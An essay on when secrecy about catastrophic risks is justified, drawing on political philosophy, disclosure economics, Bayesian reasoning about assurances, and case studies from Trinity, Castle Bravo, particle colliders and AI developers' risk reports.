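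Legislatures have trouble knowing what to ask about. Most members of the Senate's intelligence committee learned from the press that the president had authorised warrantless wiretapping. Better access would help, and Sagar notes that overseers in Germany, Norway and Canada have more of it, but he sees a deeper fault in how secret committees disclose information. Alexander Hamilton assumed that any legislature would contain at least one member sharp enough to detect a conspiracy and honest enough to warn the voters. On a secret committee, that member is not allowed to warn anyone, because the committee decides as a group what to disclose. A majority from the president's party might help him hide his mistakes, while a hostile majority might expose legitimate secrets to embarrass him, and citizens could not tell whether either was happening.

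Jeremy Bentham hoped this could be solved by reviewing decisions later, once publicity could do no more harm. He admitted that in defence and foreign affairs such a time might never come. Officials can also destroy papers, and their successors may have reasons to keep the surviving ones closed. Shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due for release, George W. Bush signed an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of past presidents.

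According to Sagar, democracies depend on leaks. Newspapers revealed the warrantless wiretapping, for example, through sources inside the government. Leaks work because they do not depend on the executive's good faith, but a state cannot make leaking legal without authorising one official to publish what it has authorised another to classify. Readers also cannot check an anonymous source. Judith Miller's anonymously sourced reports in *The New York Times* about Iraqi weapons helped make the case for war, and other journalists exposed their weakness only later. Leaks are therefore a private check on public power, and they depend on the character of a few officials and reporters. They are even less reliable for catastrophic risks, since a leak has to come before the disaster, and a conscientious employee may keep quiet for fear of publishing something dangerous.

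Sagar's objection is strong against an overseer who can report only that all is well, but weaker if she is also allowed to describe her own access, such as how many files she requested, how many she received and whether any colleague dissented. These details reveal no secrets and give citizens some basis for deciding whether to trust her. METR had a right of this kind in its November assessment of Anthropic. But an overseer's account of her access cannot reveal what she didn't know to ask for. Wyden, for example, could not have requested the file on a programme he had never heard of.

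### Authority and the right to know

Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, argues that some secrets are legitimate because a policy can have democratic authority even when citizens don't know its content. In *Necessary but Illegitimate* (2022), she starts from the common view that authority is *content-independent*, meaning that a directive binds people because someone with authority issued it, regardless of its content or the reasons for it. A referee's decision, for example, binds players even when they think it is wrong. Mokrosinska argues that if a policy's content contributes nothing to its authority, neither does citizens' knowledge of that content.

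On her account, though, a policy has no authority if it violates the rule of law or contradicts the purposes for which people have a government, such as equality and self-government. Someone must be able to check that it does neither, and people cannot demand a check on a secret they do not suspect, so only shallow secrets can qualify. Poland's concealment of CIA prisons on its territory does not qualify, both because the secret was deep and because it covered up human rights violations.

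The argument from authority does little to justify imposing a catastrophic risk. Authority explains why people should obey a directive whose reasons they cannot see, but nobody is directing the people exposed to the risk to do anything. They want to know why someone else may endanger them, and a duty to obey orders does not explain that. A private company cannot use the argument at all, since it has no political authority over the public.

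Mokrosinska also argues that the right to know has built-in limits. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), she considers the claim that access to government information is a human right because people need information to act autonomously. But people disagree about whether they need surveillance records, diplomatic cables, politicians' tax returns or something else. In a democracy the political process settles such disagreements, usually through a freedom of information law, which determines both what people may see and what they may not. Mokrosinska concludes that people have no right to information "the political decision-maker authoritatively decides to withhold".

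The argument depends heavily on the word "authoritatively", as one of Mokrosinska's own cases shows. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Belgrade organisation that had requested records from Serbia's intelligence agency. The agency had refused to release them despite an order from the country's information commissioner. It held the records, but the law gave someone else the authority to decide whether to release them. The argument therefore supports secrecy when a democratic law exempts information from disclosure, but not when the holder merely prefers to withhold it. Even a legislature should have less freedom here than her conclusion suggests, because if people need any information to run their own lives, they need to know about serious threats to those lives.

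### Necessity and later vindication

Officials most often defend a secret by saying it is necessary. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defended the secrecy of the Manhattan Project this way, arguing that self-preservation is "the most fundamental business of democratic governance". Mokrosinska thinks necessity never justifies secrecy.

She argues mainly against the view that accountability is a firm principle until the danger reaches some threshold, after which decisions should depend on the consequences. Suppose a government has fixed the threshold and then meets a danger that nobody foresaw. If avoiding disaster was a good enough reason to override the principle, it is also a good enough reason to lower the threshold, and each new danger can justify lowering it again until the principle no longer restrains anyone. Laws that list the emergencies in which exceptions are allowed have the same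 weakness because, as the legal scholar Mark Tushnet pointed out, a government facing an unlisted emergency can claim that the emergency requires it to suspend the list.

In Britain, ministers may veto the release of documents in "exceptional circumstances", and they used the veto to withhold the minutes of cabinet meetings about the invasion of Iraq. The Information Commissioner, who independently oversaw the freedom of information law, warned that if ministers vetoed most orders to release cabinet minutes, the most significant minutes would always count as exceptional.

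Mokrosinska uses the argument against Thompson as well. If necessity gives a government no authority, she says, it makes no difference that citizens have debated whether the secrecy is necessary. Her objection goes too far. The law of self-defence allows people to use force when it is necessary, and courts have applied that vague standard for centuries without abandoning the ban on violence. This works because someone other than the person who used force decides whether it was necessary. Exceptions for secrecy probably spread when the secret-keepers apply them, but that is a reason to give the decision to others. Citizens who have debated and adopted a rule about secrecy are relying on their own agreement as well as on necessity.

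Mokrosinska does not rule out necessary state secrets. She uses the philosopher David Owen's distinction between *justification* and *vindication*. A justification consists of reasons that someone can give before acting. An act is vindicated afterwards, if nobody could have given such reasons beforehand but people have, all things considered, no reason to regret it. The act remains wrong, as when people say that a politician should not have done something but that they are glad he did. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she suggests that a political community might vindicate state secrets, and leaves open whether it should do so through the courts or through public judgment.

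Vindication by outcome works badly for a risk that might leave nobody to judge it. Suppose 100 worlds each take a secret gamble, with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and a large benefit otherwise. Everyone dies in about 10 of them, so the only verdicts come from the other 90, where the survivors enjoy the benefit and may find nothing to regret. Those verdicts would be just as favourable if the chance of death had been 50 per cent, so they cannot distinguish a careful gamble from a reckless one.

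The survivors might object to the gamble itself, as passengers might object to a drunk driver who got them home safely. They would then be judging whether what the decision-maker knew at the time was a good enough reason to go ahead. But this is the same question of justification asked later, and they would still need the secret evidence to answer it.

Sagar quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that many peoples "cannot await the results of their errors without perishing". The remark applies equally to the fourth step of Gutmann and Thompson's criterion, the review after the event. When the risk is extinction, that review must take place before the decision, and overseers must examine the details if the public cannot. Review after the event is more useful when a government secretly cancels a dangerous project, because people will still be alive to judge the decision if it was wrong.

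### Disclosure hazard and national security

The best ground for keeping evidence secret is that disclosing it would be dangerous, because the secrecy then benefits the people exposed to the risk. The clearest case is a test report that would help someone make a pathogen. Secrecy can also protect sources of evidence. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before Pearl Harbor, and if they had published what they learned, Japan could have changed its codes.

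Usually only part of a document is dangerous to disclose. Officials usually argue that disclosure would expose intelligence "sources and methods", which Chinen found compelling only some of the time. Many methods are already known in general terms, and some are harder to evade than others. Protecting a source is also only as important as the intelligence it provides, which is only as important as its influence on policy. The more a government says that secret intelligence mattered to a dangerous decision, the more it strengthens both its own case for protecting the source and the public's case for seeing what the source said. Chinen adds that secrecy lets a government leave citizens to bear the harm from wrong information without having to answer for it.

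More limited secrecy is usually enough. A developer can publish its success rates and risk estimate while removing the laboratory procedure, and it can delay a report on a security flaw until it has fixed the flaw. An attacker learns very little from the statement that the risk is one in a thousand. The danger of disclosure can therefore outweigh people's claim to read a particular passage, since both disclosure and secrecy can put them at risk, but it would rarely justify hiding the risk estimate and almost never the risk ceiling.

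The national security case for secrecy is often a case of disclosure hazard in which an enemy could use the information, as when an army conceals the position of its troops. But governments use the term "national security" much more widely. A 1989 British law gives the Security Service the job of safeguarding the nation's "economic well-being", and Mokrosinska describes how security secrecy has spread into areas such as migration policy. Poland's leaders hid the CIA prisons to keep the United States as an ally against Russia, not because terrorists threatened Poland. Mokrosinska also cites the legal scholar Mark Fenster, who found that the WikiLeaks and Snowden disclosures did not support the government's claims that the secrecy had been necessary.

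National security secrets mainly benefit the citizens of one state, whereas a global catastrophe would affect everyone. A Peruvian may gain nothing from the safety of an American informant, and she has no vote on the rules that protect him. Second-order publicity within the United States does not extend to her. A government can make the secrecy easier for outsiders to accept by naming the kind of threat and setting a date for the secrecy to end. Even then, the need to protect a source cannot settle how much danger people should accept. Mokrosinska reports a similar complaint about the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, which was that reasonable citizens disagreed about how much privacy to give up for security, and the National Security Agency decided without them.

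### Candour

Decision-makers also claim that they need privacy to speak frankly. Britain's Attorney General defended the refusal to release the Iraq minutes by arguing that ministers "must have the confidence to challenge each other in private". Mokrosinska cites studies of the European Council of Ministers and the Swiss parliament to support the view that open meetings lead to more deadlock and worse debate. But *Nobody wants to be perfectly transparent*, the Independent Institute's review of Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government*, points out that open deliberation lets citizens check whether anyone is representing them and may make it harder for special interests to capture the government.

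The speakers gain directly from this kind of secrecy, but the public gains only if private discussion leads to better decisions, as it might with catastrophic risks. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release will probably say so more bluntly if she does not expect her words to be published. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, argues that the democratic ideals behind transparency, including liberty and equality, also permit people to conceal some of their deliberation and dissent.

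The need for candour can justify keeping internal conversations secret, but most of the evidence about a risk is not conversation. A test score, for example, is the same whether or not outsiders read it. Staff might run fewer tests that could produce alarming results if the developer had to publish them all, but a rule requiring certain tests would deal with that danger better than secrecy would. The company can protect its engineers by leaving out their names and still publish its conclusion, its evidence and the fact that some staff disagreed. The need for candour therefore cannot outweigh the claim of people exposed to catastrophe to know why the company went ahead.

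### Commercial advantage

Bruno holds that duties of transparency bind private actors as well as public ones. If so, a company that endangers the public needs a better reason for secrecy than owning the information. Two good candidates are the need to attract investment and the value of keeping a careful developer in the lead.

New technology is expensive to develop, and a company that had to publish everything it learned would be paying for its competitors' progress too. Patents only partly solve this problem, because an inventor has to disclose the invention to get one, and many valuable lessons, such as which experiments failed, can't be patented. Without secrecy, companies would invest less, including in safety research. Statutes protect trade secrets partly because legislatures accept this general argument.

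One public justification for secrecy is that it protects a careful developer's lead. Suppose the most careful company is a year ahead of its rivals. It can use some of that year to run extra tests or delay a release without being overtaken. If publication allowed the others to catch up within a month, the company would lose that time, and a less careful developer might take the lead. On this argument, the secrecy benefits everyone, whether or not it also benefits shareholders. McCandlish's worry about giving other developers a roadmap fits this argument well.

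The investment argument is a good reason to hide how a company built its product, but a poor reason to hide how dangerous the product is. Rivals cannot copy a model by learning that it failed a safety test. The company may lose customers who hear about the failure, but it has no right to keep them by leaving them ignorant of a danger, and the gain from doing so would go to its shareholders.

Even a slight change in the probability of extinction can outweigh a very large commercial loss. Suppose that publication would cost a developer $10 billion, but would let outsiders find a mistake, and that correcting it would cut the chance of killing everyone by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, this would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, at a cost of $1.25 million each. American regulators routinely accept several times that cost to prevent a death.

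The same arithmetic can support secrecy. If publication helped a reckless rival enough to raise the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would cause 8,000 expected deaths, so a careful developer's argument for protecting its lead should not be dismissed as greed. But outsiders need evidence that the developer is more careful than its rivals, that it will use its lead to improve safety, and that the rivals don't already know what it is hiding. As with Sidgwick's secret exceptions, every rival can make the same argument for itself, and if they all do, none will publish.

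A concern for safety also gives the careful developer a reason to publish some of its secrets. If it has found a way to make models less dangerous, its reckless rivals most need to know about it. It could publish its safety methods, test results and risk estimates while withholding the techniques that make its models more capable. The public needs some evidence that competitors can also use, such as a measurement of how much AI has accelerated the company's own research. In such cases, the company could publish a rough figure and state its reason for each redaction. People exposed to the risk could reasonably accept a redaction that keeps a dangerous technique from a reckless rival, but they would have no reason to accept one that only protects the company's sales.

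## What outsiders may infer from evidence they are not shown

Even when a developer has a good reason to redact a passage, the people exposed to the risk still have to judge what it might have contained. In the simplest case, outsiders can draw inferences only from the silence of whoever holds the evidence. In the early 1980s, economists worked out how buyers should interpret the silence of a salesman who knows more about the product than they do.

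### Silence as bad news

Suppose ten developers each know how dangerous their own model is, on a scale from 1 for the safest to 10 for the most dangerous, and no two have the same score. Everyone knows this. Publishing a score costs nothing, and a false score would be caught. If all ten stay silent, the public can only assume the average, 5.5, for each of them, so the developer with a 1 does better by publishing. The remaining scores average 6, so the developer with a 2 now does better by publishing too. This continues until only the developer with a 10 is left, and it gains nothing by publishing because the public can already infer its score.

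Economists call this the *unravelling result*. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved versions of it. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer adopts what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assumes anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to show everything. Milgrom thought the same model would fit a regulated firm facing its regulator.

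The salesman can always show all his data, so he will withhold some only if doing so leaves the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the full data would. But a buyer who interprets reports correctly cannot be too optimistic on average. If the buyer's opinion is never too low and is right on average, it must always be right, so the salesman has hidden nothing that matters.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Sellers have to tell the truth, and according to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, they will if the laws against fraud are strong enough. The buyer also has to know that there is something to disclose. Milgrom admitted that his buyer could in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but few readers of a risk report can do that.

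Publishing may also hurt a developer commercially, for example by giving away a trade secret. Suppose a developer's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and publishing hurts the developer as much as a rise of 0.1 in the public's estimate of that risk. Developers whose risk is above 0.8 then stay silent, and the public estimates their risk at 0.9. So a modest commercial loss can explain why some developers stay silent, but their silence is still almost as alarming. If the loss is as high as 0.5, nobody publishes and the public learns nothing from silence.

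Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's earlier review and a great deal from the November one. The change could equally well mean that the November material was worse news, as a strict sceptic would conclude, or that publishing it would have helped rivals more, since the later review concerned how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses another reason for silence, that a firm may not know what its audience wants to hear. Here, a large speed-up would please many investors and frighten many other readers.

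Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows him the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each piece left out is no better than the worst one he saw. A reader can assume the same about tests missing from a risk report, provided she knows which tests the developer ran. Casar therefore had good reason to ask which models and what period Anthropic's 141,006 test runs covered.

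Actual audiences are often less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. According to Big Think, customers sometimes fail to notice that a business may have reason to reveal only its good news. A developer can therefore gain by withholding evidence, even though a careful reader would hold this against it.

### When silence may be innocent

Managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's later earnings. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation. In its model, investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or nothing to disclose, so managers can withhold bad news without their silence giving it away.

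A legal bar on disclosure has the same effect. Suppose a developer's risk is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and that with probability *L*, regardless of how high the risk is, the law bars the developer from publishing the evidence. If there is no bar, publishing is free. The developer wants the public's estimate of its risk to be as low as possible, and the public cannot tell whether a silent developer is barred.

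Let *s* be the risk that the public infers from silence. A developer that is free to publish will do so if its risk is below *s* and keep quiet if its risk is above *s*. The silent developers therefore include two groups:

- Barred developers, who make up a share *L* of all developers and have an average risk of 1/2.
- Developers who are free to publish but are hiding a risk above *s*. They make up a share (1 − *L*)(1 − *s*) of all developers, and their average risk is halfway between *s* and 1, or (1 + *s*)/2.

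If the public reasons correctly, *s* equals the average risk of everyone who is silent:

*s* = [*L*/2 + (1 − *L*)(1 − *s*)(1 + *s*)/2] ÷ [*L* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *s*)]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives *Ls*² = (1 − *s*)². Taking the positive square root of each side gives √*L* · *s* = 1 − *s*, and so

*s* = 1/(1 + √*L*)

The same algebra shows that a share √*L* of all developers stay silent, and that the law really bars a share √*L* of those.

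| Chance that the law bars disclosure (*L*) | Risk that the public infers from silence (*s*) | Share of developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who are barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | – |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |

When *L* is 0, the unravelling result holds again and the public assumes the worst of any silent developer. When *L* is 1, nobody could have published, so the public learns nothing from silence and keeps its original average of 0.5. When *L* is 0.25, half of the silent developers are barred from publishing, with an average risk of 0.5, and the other half are hiding risks that average 0.83. The public cannot tell the two groups apart, so it assigns 0.67 to both. It therefore greatly overestimates the danger from a barred developer with a risk of 0.1 and considerably underestimates the danger from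 a developer hiding a risk of 0.95.

Developers with the most to hide benefit when excuses for silence are common, because outsiders can then infer less from silence. These developers therefore have reason to sign contracts that forbid disclosure, or to welcome a government's decision to classify their results. Glomar responses, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that records exist, use the same logic legitimately. Agencies give them even when there are no records, so that a refusal doesn't reveal that records exist.

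### What a certificate changes

Now suppose that a judge, or someone else whom everybody trusts, gives a certificate to any developer that the law bars from publishing, and to no other. The public then assigns a risk of 0.5 to a certified developer, whatever *L* is. A developer without a certificate who stays silent must have chosen to, so the unravelling argument applies to the remaining developers and they publish. At *L* = 0.25, the certificate lowers the public's estimate for barred developers from 0.67 to 0.5 and exposes the developers who had been passing as barred.

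The certificate removes the suspicion created by a barred developer's silence and returns the public to its earlier view, but it does not show that the developer is safe. If people should tolerate a risk of at most 1 per cent and they initially thought it averaged 50 per cent, even a genuine excuse leaves them with no reason to accept the project.

Even 0.5 is too low if dangerous evidence is more likely to be secret. Test results from a model that knows a great deal about pathogens could help an attacker, whereas results from one that knows nothing about them are harmless to publish. Suppose the probability of a bar equals the risk, so that the law bars disclosure in 90 per cent of cases where the risk is 0.9 and 10 per cent of cases where it is 0.1. The average risk among barred developers is then 2/3, and a certificate that the bar is real is evidence of higher risk. Outsiders should therefore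 sometimes worry more when a developer says that its results are too hazardous to release.

A certificate must also concern a restriction on disclosure that the holder of the evidence cannot lift. Classification is such a restriction for a company, but the government that classified the evidence can declassify it. A judge could certify that officials had followed the classification rules, but their silence would still be voluntary.

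The law can also change what outsiders infer from silence by punishing those who hide bad news. *No news is good news* models how the risk of a lawsuit leads investors to expect firms to disclose negative information. If investors hear nothing, they conclude that there was probably nothing bad to report, and the share price benefits. A duty to report serious incidents could let outsiders draw the same conclusion from a developer's silence, provided that violations are discovered and the penalty is large enough to deter them. Without reliable enforcement, a developer with bad news could stay silent too, and outsiders could infer little. The threat of a penalty is weakest for the largest disasters, because there might be no court left to impose it.

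### What an assurance is worth

Developers and governments seldom stay completely silent and usually say that the evidence supports them. The unravelling argument does not apply to such assurances, because it assumes that nobody can get away with a lie. An assurance is weaker evidence the more often the speaker would give it if it were false.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. For the statement "the system is safe", it gives

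P(unsafe | "safe") = P("safe" | unsafe)P(unsafe) ÷ [P("safe" | unsafe)P(unsafe) + P("safe" | safe)P(safe)]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and that developers say "safe" about 99 per cent of the safe systems and 60 per cent of the unsafe ones. They will then call 891 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones "safe". Someone who hears "safe" should therefore lower the probability that the system is unsafe from 10 per cent to 60 in 951, or about 6.3 per cent.

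An outside checker says "safe" about 95 per cent of safe systems and only 10 per cent of unsafe ones. Among 1,000 systems, 100 of them unsafe, she approves 855 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones, so her approval lowers the probability that a system is unsafe from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent (10 in 865). She raises more false alarms than the developer, 45 against 9, but her approval is much stronger evidence of safety because she seldom gives it to an unsafe system. If a developer said "safe" about every system, the probability would stay at 10 per cent.

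The developer's refusal to call its own system safe is strong evidence that the system is unsafe. In this example, the developer does not call 49 systems safe, and 40 of those are unsafe, so its refusal raises the probability that a system is unsafe to about 82 per cent. This is the usual reason for believing people who speak against their own interest, but it is weaker in an industry where warning that a model is dangerous can also advertise how capable it is.

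Repeating an assurance does not make it stronger evidence. A developer may give the same assurance in a risk report, a blog post, an interview, a letter to a legislator and a filing for investors. A reader who treated these as five independent pieces of evidence would lower the probability from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent, although she had learned nothing new after the first. Several agencies or companies can also agree because they all rely on one informant, as happened with some of the claims about Iraqi weapons.

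The same caution applies when a developer and a checker agree. If they make their mistakes independently, two verdicts of "safe" lower the probability that the system is unsafe to about 0.7 per cent. If the checker misses only dangers that the developer has also missed, the probability stays at about 1.2 per cent, the same as with her verdict alone. If the developer chooses which files she sees, she may call 60 per cent of the unsafe systems safe, as the developer does. Her approval would then leave the probability at 6.6 per cent, slightly higher than with the developer's assurance alone. Outside evaluators therefore need to tell readers how much access they had.

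Error rates are the hardest numbers to get. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's thousands of predictions with the weather, but nobody can compile such a record for verdicts on catastrophe. Outsiders have to judge from smaller matters, such as how often a developer has revised its earlier reassurances and in which direction. For example, Anthropic revised its February assessment from "very low" to "low". The revision counts against the company's accuracy, though Anthropic announced it itself, which counts in favour of its honesty.

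### The chance that the argument is wrong

An honest and well-informed expert can still be mistaken, and for very small risks that possibility may outweigh the risk she has calculated. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

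A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning is correct. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we estimate a one in a thousand chance that it has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, which makes the total about a thousand times the published figure. If the catastrophe did occur, the report's reasoning would almost certainly have been flawed.

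A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

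The objection that an unknown error could as easily mean a lower risk as a higher one holds for moderate estimates but not for very small ones. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, but it can be higher by far more. The three philosophers also applied the argument to their own method. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that it was wrong and that we should take reports at face value, the remaining 10 per cent would raise a one in a billion estimate to about one in ten million.

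Secrecy can raise P(not A), the chance that the argument is flawed, because fewer people are able to find a flaw. Suppose open criticism would have cut that chance from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. With the other figures as before, keeping the argument secret raises the total risk from about one in a million to about one in 100,000, even if the evidence is excellent and everybody involved is honest. An outsider who reads only the conclusion should therefore put the risk of a secret project above the official figure, by an amount that depends on who checked the work and how.

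### The calculation before Trinity

In the summer of 1942, American physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might destroy the world by accident. Edward Teller had noticed that the explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth. The heat might make light atoms in the air or the sea fuse, and each fusion would release more heat. According to Nautilus, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, who drove him to a lake where they could talk in secret. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

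Hans Bethe and others soon satisfied themselves that the fire could not spread. The fullest surviving account of the reasoning is LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Teller and two colleagues wrote in 1946, a year after the Trinity test. It probably resembles the wartime calculation, though nobody can be sure that it is identical.

The physicists compared how fast fusing nitrogen nuclei would heat the air with how fast electrons would radiate that energy away through the transparent atmosphere. A chain reaction could continue only if the heating outpaced the loss. Where they were uncertain, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough. Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin fell to a factor of about 1.6 at extremely high temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough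 air to those temperatures. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-sustaining chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The physicists still asked for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) credits the team with taking the danger seriously but criticizes the conditions in which they checked it. Wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from reviewing the calculation, so it received less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The physicists also badly wanted the bomb to be possible because they feared Germany would build one first, which made them vulnerable to motivated thinking. Ord doubts that a handful of scientists from a single country had the right to decide for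 everyone else that the checking was good enough.

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics but not a nuclear specialist, raised a similar complaint in 1946, before the United States exploded a bomb under water. He wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked exceedingly weak to an outsider. He also feared that the public would turn against science altogether if it later learned how thin the evidence had been.

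The wartime physicists were right about the atmosphere. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a much fuller analysis and found that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans as they are. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain. But this analysis came 34 years too late for the people exposed to the risk to use it.

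### The error at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, and Ord and colleagues give a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The Castle Bravo bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers at Los Alamos expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and lithium-7 to do nothing, but lithium-7 supplied more of the energy. They had the right general theory but had left an important reaction out of their model. Ord observes that they had spent longer on this calculation, and knew more about fusion, than when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. He argues that before Trinity we should have demanded a chance of less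 than 1 per cent that the atmospheric calculation contained a major error. Castle Bravo makes it hard to be confident that the laboratory met that standard.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier work. The designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict what would happen, so wrongly ignoring a lithium reaction led directly to an error in their prediction. The physicists who studied the atmosphere asked whether disaster was possible even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger, and such an argument can hold despite many mistakes about the details. It can still fail because of a mechanism that nobody has thought of, and Castle Bravo shows that excellent physicists can overlook one. Open review might also have missed the lithium reaction.

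An outsider who wants to judge a secret estimate should ask whether it is a best guess or an upper limit based on pessimistic assumptions. A developer can answer without revealing any test results.

### The published reviews of particle colliders

Critics raised similar fears about two machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider at CERN near Geneva. They worried that the collisions might produce a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. This time the physicists published their arguments for safety.

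The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, particles from space that have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. One influential analysis used them to estimate that the Brookhaven machine had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing dangerous strange matter. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, far higher than the risk it was meant to estimate.

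In 2005 the cosmologist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this argument. Our own survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if such disasters were common in the universe, anyone alive to consider the question would find that their own planet had been spared. They corrected for this effect and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. By then the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years.

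Publication let two outsiders find and repair the gap, whereas wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking the calculation about the atmosphere before Trinity. But if the flaw had concealed a real danger, the two would have found it five years too late. Publishing an argument makes its errors easier to find, but it protects people from a catastrophe only if the decision-maker waits long enough for critics to check it.

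The 2008 review of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had a stronger structure, because all three of its arguments would have to fail before there was any danger. The first was that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. The second was that black holes stable enough to be dangerous would probably keep their electric charge, and charged ones produced by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. For the third, Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow. Either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

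Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but thought it insufficient. They supposed that the experiment could acceptably cause at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must then stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15 per cent, and they knew of no good reason to put it that low. Anyone can dispute these figures, because both the argument and the criticism are public.

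*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No human argument is reliable enough to support a real-world probability that small. If the chance of a flaw in the argument were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster given the flaw were also one in a trillion, the risk would be 10⁻²⁴, more than ten thousand trillion times greater than the probabilities Mangano described. A developer that gave an extremely small figure and withheld the reasoning would tell the public almost nothing except that it was confident.

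### When a small group reviews well

A few people working in secret can check an argument very thoroughly. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the physicists on the ground that some of the best minds of their generation, including Bethe, Teller and Oppenheimer, did the calculations and reviewed them together. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces a 1991 interview in which Bethe dismissed the idea that he had worried about the atmosphere during the test and agreed that he had been completely certain.

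The defence has force because the project already had Bethe, an authority on fusion, and a large share of the physicists able to find a mistake in the calculation. Publishing it in 1945 would have added few competent critics and might have helped Germany or the Soviet Union. A secret review loses much more when most of the experts are outside it, as they were with the anthropic flaw in the collider argument.

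Bethe's certainty is weaker evidence. It is informative only if he would have been less certain had the calculation been wrong, and people who have overlooked something usually feel just as sure as people who have not. Outsiders learn more from how the group worked. Ord suggests that, even in wartime, the project could have had a "red team" to argue against the bomb and a second group of physicists to analyse the danger separately and see whether they reached the same answer for the same reasons.

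A second team helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first team's. Suppose each team has a one in 100 chance of missing a fatal flaw. If they work separately, the chance that both miss it is one in 10,000. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that both miss it because they share a false assumption, the total rises to about one in 900, and adding a third team with the same training would barely lower it. Outsiders need to know whether the reviewers learned their assumptions from the people they were reviewing, and a laboratory can tell them that without publishing any results. In 1945 the public could not have asked, because it did not know that Los Alamos was building a bomb.

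## Classified intelligence as a case for war

The physicists at Los Alamos kept their calculation secret, but any of them could repeat it. A government that relies on intelligence about another state asks for more trust, because much of its evidence consists of informants' claims, intercepted conversations and analysts' interpretations of both. In 2002 the American and British governments used evidence of this kind to argue that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build a nuclear one. They invaded in March 2003. American-led teams then searched the country for more than a year without finding stockpiles or an active nuclear programme.

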